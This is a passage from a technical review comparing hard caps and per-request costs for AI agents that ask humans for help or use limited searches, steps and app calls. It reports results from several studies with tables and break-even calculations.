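Sun and colleagues also tested caps of six, seven and eight, which the agents had not seen in training. On a set of 125 two-part questions, accuracy rose from about 40% with a cap of five to about 42% with a cap of eight, a gain of only two or three questions. The strongest competitor levelled off at about 37%.

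The higher caps may also have made little difference. On another set of questions, with a cap of six, the agent answered 39.8% correctly and got 0.354 correct answers per search, which works out to about 1.1 searches per question. At that rate, the agent would rarely run out of searches. The result shows that an unfamiliar number in the instructions doesn't confuse the agent, but it is weak evidence that the agent could plan how to use eight searches.

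The budget display used in training also matters. When Sun and colleagues showed the agent its remaining count throughout training and then hid it during testing, accuracy fell, most sharply at low caps. Restoring the count for the fully trained agent did not help. A designer should finish training with the same display the agent will have in use.

### A wider test of unfamiliar budgets

Lamb and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained Qwen3.5 models to carry out requests in simulated phone and web apps, with a limit on steps, tokens or app calls. The agents saw their total and remaining budget at every turn. Each agent trained with six budgets for one kind of limit. The tests on steps and app calls included budgets between these six and outside their range. The better training methods kept their advantage at the unfamiliar budgets.

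The advantage also held on harder tasks. In a test with new apps, the larger model's success kept rising with step budgets above 29, the largest in its training. Without retraining, the agents also did better on a separate set of personal-assistant tasks than models that hadn't trained to respect a budget.

For comparison, another agent saw the same budget figures but earned reward only for finishing the task. It spent about the same amount whatever its budget, and it often overspent. Showing an agent its remaining budget therefore isn't enough to make it adapt, even to budgets that appear in its training, and the reward has to depend on the budget too.

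Requests for help are probably most like calls to the apps, where the results were less encouraging. The trained agents made more calls on harder tasks but hardly changed how many they made when the stated budget changed.

The trained agents also did more per step when the limit was tighter, making about 1.9 app calls per step when they had ten steps, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. An agent with a cap on messages to a person could similarly ask more by putting several questions in each message, unless the software counts each question separately, as Rajput and Vogelstein's does.

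The way training handles overruns may also matter for help requests. Lamb and colleagues trained some agents by stopping every episode at its budget, and others by letting them exceed the budget but giving them no reward if they did. Averaged over all budgets, the agents that were stopped were 7.6 percentage points behind the best method at each budget, while those that could run over were 3.3 points behind. A designer could likewise have a simulated helper answer requests beyond the cap during training and withhold the reward from any episode that used them, though this would be harder to justify with a human helper. Even so, no method in their study kept every episode within its budget without software to enforce it.

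### Training for a helper who may be absent

The object-finding robot in *Good Time to Ask*, which always had a helper in training, was almost useless without one. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues trained two more robots in the same simulated kitchens, one with the helper present in 25% of episodes and the other in 75%. Each robot could tell whether the helper was there.

The table shows how often each robot found familiar types of object:

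| Helper in training | Familiar kitchens, no helper | Familiar kitchens, with helper | New kitchens, no helper | New kitchens, with helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 35.2% | – | 18.6% | – |
| 25% of episodes | 40.6% | 51.6% | 23.1% | 35.7% |
| 75% of episodes | 33.9% | 72.1% | 18.1% | 50.1% |
| Always | 4.8% | 70.9% | 1.3% | 71.4% |

In familiar kitchens, a robot trained with the helper present 75% of the time does as well as any other when the helper is there, and nearly as well as one trained without the helper when it is absent.

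In new kitchens, the same training lowered success with the helper from 71.4% to 50.1%. This may be partly because the robot asked less. With the helper present, asking made up 19% of its actions, compared with 42% for the robot that always had help.

The best choice therefore depends on how often the helper will be available. If the helper is there with probability p, the always-helped robot succeeds 71.4p + 1.3(1 − p)% of the time in new kitchens, and the robot with 75% help succeeds 50.1p + 18.1(1 − p)% of the time. The two rates are equal when p is about 0.44. Above that, the always-helped robot finds more objects overall, but it almost always fails when the helper is away.

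A designer who knows at the start of each task whether the helper is available can avoid this choice by keeping two policies. If the helper is present half the time, the always-helped policy alone succeeds in about 36% of tasks in new kitchens, and the policy with 75% help succeeds in about 34%. A robot that used the always-helped policy when the helper was present and the policy with 25% help otherwise would succeed in about 47%.

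Switching between policies doesn't solve the problem of a helper leaving during a task. In Zhang and colleagues' training, the helper was available for either the whole episode or none of it, so their robots never practiced losing help partway through. Singh and colleagues' frozen robot is safer in this respect because it learned to navigate before it had any help. If nobody answers, the software can let the robot choose its own next move.

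### Inside and outside the trained range

These experiments test quite different distances from training:

| Study | What changed | Values in training | Between trained values | Beyond trained values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Penalty for failure | 1 to 30 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Berant and colleagues | Cost per question | 0, 2 and 20 | Asking rate changed smoothly | Not tested |
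| Sun and colleagues | Cap on searches | 1 to 5 | None exist | Small gains at 6 to 8 |
| Lamb and colleagues | Budget for steps or app calls | Six values | Advantage remained | Advantage remained |
| Zavidnyi and colleagues | Cap on answer length | One value | None exist | Fell far behind the original model |

Zhang and colleagues' robots don't fit in the table because those with partial help had trained both with and without a helper. The trials in new kitchens tested a change of place more than a change in the limit on help.

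No study in the table trained an agent under one range of caps on human help and tested it under another. The evidence on caps comes from limits on searches, steps, app calls and tokens, and an agent can usually predict the result of one more of these better than the result of one more request for help. The evidence on changing costs involves help, but only at costs within the range used in training.

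If an agent must work under a cap above its trained range, the designer can avoid showing it an unfamiliar number. Suppose the agent in the five-step example trained with a cap of two and now has three requests. The software can display "two left" until the agent has used one request, then show the true count. The agent then gains 1.865, which is close to the best possible 1.909, instead of the 1.409 it gets by stopping after two requests. If the cost is above the trained range, the designer can enter the highest trained cost and add a cap, although the agent will then ask more readily than the new cost justifies.

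## Comparing caps and costs at equal help

Comparing the success rates of an agent trained with a cap and one trained with a per-request cost is fair only if both use the same amount of help, because an agent that gets more help usually succeeds more often. Giving both agents the same cap doesn't ensure this, since one of them may leave much of it unused.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training*, trained a small model to choose at every step whether a cheap or an expensive language model acts next. Calls to the expensive model work like requests for help. The researchers trained this router with a lower and a higher cost on spending, then capped the number of expensive calls in software. On simulated household chores, the results were:

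| Cap on calls | Lower cost: calls made | Lower cost: success | Higher cost: calls made | Higher cost: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 48.0% | 4.8 | 54.2% |
| 10 | 9.8 | 54.5% | 7.5 | 56.6% |
| 15 | 13.8 | 60.0% | 8.3 | 55.5% |

With a cap of 15, the router trained at the lower cost scored 4.5 points higher, but it made 13.8 calls while the router trained at the higher cost made 8.3. The higher-cost router performed better with 7.5 calls than the lower-cost router did with 9.8. It never made as many as 14 calls, so its performance at that level is unknown.

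### Matching agents at equal help

Researchers can compare the agents more fairly by running each one at several caps or costs and plotting its success against the average number of requests it made. Singh and colleagues drew such a plot for Ask4Help, with the share of steps the helper took in place of the number of requests. An agent whose curve is higher everywhere is better however much help is available, but if the curves cross, which agent is better depends on the amount of help.

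*YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that can call on an expert, reduces the curve of average return to one number, the area under it, using six settings with 1,600 episodes at each. This is better than picking one convenient setting, but two curves that cross can have the same area.

Two agents rarely make the same number of requests, so the designer has to interpolate to compare them at equal help. Suppose an agent trained with a cost averages 1.2 requests and succeeds 64% of the time. A capped agent averages 0.9 requests and succeeds 60% of the time with a cap of one, and averages 1.5 requests and succeeds 66% of the time with a cap of two. Using each cap in a random half of episodes gives an average of 1.2 requests and 63% success, so the agent trained with a cost is one percentage point ahead at equal help.

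*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) matches agents another way, by giving a trained question-asker's rival the same allowance. On one set of questions, this let the rival ask 43% more. The gap in coverage narrowed but didn't close, so the trained model's remaining lead came from what it asked.

Agents that make the same number of requests on average can still differ widely in how many they make per episode. In the five-step example, a cost that led to two requests on average produced three or more in 32% of episodes. Lamb and colleagues make the same point about limits on expected spending, which can be met on average even when individual episodes often exceed them. A comparison should therefore report the share of episodes with more requests than a user would accept.

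Help used in training also matters. Singh and colleagues trained their asking policy for 15 million steps. If the planner chose 12% of those steps, about the same share as after training, it supplied 1.8 million moves, roughly what the trained robot would use in 100,000 tasks. Singi and colleagues' HULA needed no expert in training, while each agent trained with a per-request cost used about 70,000 expert calls. Spread over 10,000 later tasks, that adds seven calls per task.

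The methods should also get the same training data. Singh and colleagues compared their policy with a rule that made the robot ask for help when it was unsure of its next move. The robot used with their policy had learned to navigate in only 45 of the 60 training homes, so they tested the rule on a robot trained in all 60.

### Eight language models under caps

*Ask Less, Ask Better* has the most detailed comparison at equal help. In it, Zhang and colleagues tested eight language models on 382 customer-service tasks covering online retail, airline bookings, telecom support and product shopping. Another language model played the customer and revealed its preferences only when asked.

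The cap exempts messages that company rules require, such as identity checks and confirmations before cancelling an order, unless the agent adds an optional question. A language model labels which messages count toward the cap. Its labels matched human labels 91% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

Zhang and colleagues also measure how much attention each question takes:

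attention cost of a message = 1 + (1 − readability/20) + (1 − value/10)

A language model scores each message from 0 to 20 for readability and from 0 to 10 for value. A question is valuable if the task needs the answer and only the user can supply it. A message that scores 16 for readability and 8 for value has a cost of 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. A confusing request for a price already on the product page could have a cost of almost 3.

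To check this measure, two people compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they saw a difference, they judged the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time. Nearly all of this agreement came from the value score. Readability alone predicted their choices little better than chance, though the pairs differed little in readability.

The table shows averages over all eight models and four kinds of task. The last column is the share of the gain from unlimited asking that each limit preserves:

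| Limit | Messages with optional questions | Attention cost saved | Reward (0–100) | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.84 | – | 49.4 | 100% |
| Cap of three | 1.90 | 36% | 46.6 | 80% |
| Cap of two | 1.45 | 52% | 45.4 | 71% |
| Cap of one | 0.84 | 73% | 42.3 | 49% |
| Instruction to ask sparingly | 2.43 | 16% | 47.0 | 83% |
| Value gate | 2.91 | −4% | 47.4 | 86% |
| No optional questions | 0 | 100% | 35.4 | 0% |

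The caps kept 86% to 94% of the total reward, but that total includes the 35.4 points the agents earned without asking anything. The cap of one lost about half of the reward that asking questions added.

The instruction to ask sparingly was roughly as efficient as a cap, but it saved much less. For the same amount of attention, it earned 0.8 points less than a mixture of caps, a difference small enough to be chance. The cap's main advantage over the instruction is therefore control over the number of questions.

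### What a saved question is worth

Whether a cap is worthwhile depends on how much reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost. Without a limit, the agents used 4.42 units per session. A cap of three reduced this to 2.84 and lowered reward by 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. The break-even valuation is the reward lost divided by the attention saved:

0.028 / (4.42 − 2.84) ≈ 0.018

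The same calculation gives about 0.018 for a cap of two and 0.022 for a cap of one. A user who would give up more than about two points of reward (out of 100) to avoid one unit should prefer a cap to unlimited questions. The cap of three removed 0.94 messages per session and lowered reward by 2.8 points, or about three points per message removed.

Results vary widely between the models in these averages. GPT-6-Astra gained 7.8 points per unit of attention cost when it could ask freely, while GPT-4.1 gained 1.6. On telecom tasks, GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 questions and gained 31.9 points, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points.

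A model that is better at asking for help should therefore get a larger cap, even though a weaker model may seem to need more help. At a valuation of 0.03, each unit of help has to add three points to be worthwhile. Among the settings that allowed questions, GPT-6-Astra did best with a cap of three, Grok-4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B with two, and the other five models with one. Giving each model its own best cap added 0.9 points over the best shared cap. That is probably an overestimate, because Zhang and colleagues used the same results to choose the caps and measure the gain.

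With three points deducted per unit of attention, GPT-4.1 did better without asking questions, when it earned 38.0 points. With a cap of one question, it earned 39.5 points but used 1.29 units of attention, leaving 35.6 after the deduction.

### What the count leaves out

Exempt messages add a lot to the customer's total effort. Without a cap, a session averaged 3.44 of them, compared with 2.84 messages containing optional questions. When Zhang and colleagues charged one unit for each exempt message, the savings fell from 73% to 38% with a cap of one, from 52% to 27% with a cap of two, and from 36% to 17% with a cap of three. The exemption is still sensible, since an agent shouldn't skip an identity check to save a question, but a company should report totals both with and without exempt messages.

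Agents can also fit several questions into one message. With no limit, 52.5% of optional messages contained more than one question, and with a cap of one this rose to 64.1%. The effect on the savings was small, as the cap of one removed 70% of messages and 68% of individual questions.

On the shopping tasks, a cap of one question kept 93% of the gain from asking, compared with 20% to 35% on the other tasks. A shopper can give size, colour and price limit in one reply, but a support problem may need several exchanges. A cap of three raised attention cost on the shopping tasks by 10%. The software can only block questions, so the extra ones must have come from telling the agents they could ask "at most three", which apparently led some models to ask more.

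Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve the agents' questions. The same model checked each optional question against a stored record of the user's replies before it was sent, and could approve, rewrite or block it. Under the same caps, this review lowered attention cost by 13% and reward by 0.8 points. Compared with capped agents without the review at the same attention cost, reward was 0.2 points higher, which is not a detectable difference, and the questions scored as more valuable.

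The value score covers only questions the agent asked, not useful ones that the review blocked. On the shopping tasks, the reviewed agents learned fewer of the customer's hidden requirements than capped agents that asked equally often. The review often wrongly treated the options on a product page as the customer's preferences, though a list of waist sizes, for example, doesn't show which size the customer wears.

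### A gate in place of a per-request cost

The value gate is the study's closest equivalent to a per-request cost. It comes from *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), in which agents weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort it requires of the user. In the paper's own tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

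In Zhang and colleagues' adaptation, the model lists up to five interpretations of what the user wants and gives each a probability. It then proposes up to four questions and predicts the answers. A question passes if its answer is expected to raise the probability of the most likely interpretation by more than 0.27 on average.

Unsurprisingly, this saved nothing. In a sample of reviews, the best available question passed the threshold 82% of the time. Optional confirmations and suggestions bypassed the gate, and on the support tasks the agent still sent a rejected question after two failed revisions.

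Zhang and colleagues then tested a stricter gate on three GPT models, checking every optional message and enforcing rejections. Messages fell from 3.40 per session to 1.73 at a threshold of 0.50 and to 0.44 at 0.65. This weakens their conclusion that only a hard cap reliably controls how often agents ask, because the stricter gate controlled it too.

The gate selected worse questions, though. At the 0.50 threshold, the agents earned 51.0 points and used 2.58 units of attention. The same models earned 54.5 points using 2.31 units with a cap of two, and 56.2 points using 3.09 units with a cap of three. A mixture of those caps that uses 2.58 units earns about 55.1 points, roughly four more than the gate. When Zhang and colleagues matched each model and task separately, they found a gap of 4.2 points at the 0.50 threshold and 3.0 at the stricter one.

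They also added the original gate to capped agents. These agents asked as often as agents with only a cap but earned 4.6 points less at equal attention cost. The gate's estimates of a question's value did not correlate with the judge's scores for the questions it approved. One likely reason is that the gate measures certainty, and an agent can become much more certain about a detail that doesn't affect the outcome.

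These results are evidence against this particular gate, but they show much less about training with a per-request cost, where the agent learns from the outcomes of many episodes which questions are worth asking.

### How far the results support caps

Zhang and colleagues didn't train any of the eight models with either limit. They wrote the cap into the instructions and enforced it in software. The savings of 36% to 73% are relative to agents with no limit, so they are good evidence for limiting questions but much weaker evidence for choosing a cap over a cost. An agent trained with a suitable cost might have dropped the least useful questions by itself.

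The simulated customers also affect how harmful a cap looks. In a smaller test with 20 tasks from each of the three support areas, Zhang and colleagues compared their usual customers with customers following the benchmarks' original instructions. A cap of one lowered GPT-6-Astra's reward from 78.3 to 58.3 with the usual customers, but only from 88.3 to 85.8 with the original instructions. Nobody knows which customers are more realistic, so a company should test a cap on its own conversations before relying on either result.

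Caps did worse on research tasks, where the user remembers between two and twenty further clues about something the agent has to find. Across five models and caps from one to eight, the caps saved an average of 15.6% of attention cost and lowered average reward from 32.7 to 29.6. This is a loss of about seven points per unit saved, so unlimited asking was better at Zhang and colleagues' valuation of three points per unit. They chose this valuation after seeing the results, but unlimited asking is better at any valuation below about seven points. A broad question reveals only one clue, so an agent can't make up for a tight cap by asking for everything at once.

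### Agents trained under a limit

Singh and colleagues trained their policy under a cap in the test with at most 20 helped steps, where it beat the confidence rule 70% to 61%. This is good evidence that learning when to ask can improve results under a cap. The test doesn't compare a cap with a cost, because both methods had the same cap.

The 70% can't be compared at equal help with the 86.3% that Singh and colleagues' policy achieved without a cap, because they don't report how much help the capped robot used. It probably received much less. The uncapped policy used only 17 helped steps on average, which is below the cap of 20, but a cap still reduces help in episodes that need more than 20 steps. For example, if half the episodes need no help and the other half need 34 steps, the average is 17, and the cap cuts it to 10.

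Zhang, Xia and colleagues trained their router only with costs. They argue that training it under a cap is unstable, because the reward changes abruptly at the limit. Under a tight cap, the router trained at the lower cost used its calls too early. On the household chores with a cap of five, it did slightly worse than using the expensive model until the calls ran out (48.0% against 49.5%). The researchers suggest training future routers to account for the remaining budget. Sun and colleagues' search agents show that training under a hard cap can work, at least for searches.

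Lamb and colleagues' budget-aware agents come closest to a direct test. Besides stopping episodes at the budget, the researchers tried a method that let them continue but subtracted a cost for every unit used:

reward = success − spending / (2 × budget), with the penalty never above 1

With a budget of ten steps, each step reduces the reward by 0.05, so a success that uses all ten earns 0.5. In testing, a success counted only if it stayed within the budget. Averaged over eight experiments, agents trained with this per-step cost were 3.8 percentage points behind the best method at each budget, and agents that were stopped at the budget during training were 7.6 points behind. A third method applied the same penalty only to steps beyond the budget, much like ASK-TO-ACT's penalty for extra questions. It did worst, at 14.0 points behind.

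This suggests that a per-unit cost can work well for training an agent that will later work under a cap. The evidence is weaker on whether to use a cap or a cost after training, because every agent was tested under the same cap. The per-unit cost also shrinks as the stated budget grows, unlike a fixed cost per request. Most of the comparisons use a single training run, and none of the budgets limited requests for help. Stopping episodes early also reduces the computation needed for training, which the comparison doesn't take into account.

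No published study seems to have trained the same help-seeking agent under a cap and with a per-request cost, then compared the two at equal help. Such a study would need to use the same starting agent, helper and tasks for both methods, and to test several caps. For each cap, it would need to adjust the cost until the average number of requests matched. Min and colleagues' method for finding a cost that meets a target could help with this.

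In theory, an average budget can't do worse than a cap, so the experiment would mainly measure how large the per-request cost's advantage is in practice and whether training problems cancel it out. Reliably detecting a difference of three percentage points when both agents succeed about half the time would take more than 4,000 independent episodes per agent, though running both agents on the same tasks would reduce that number.
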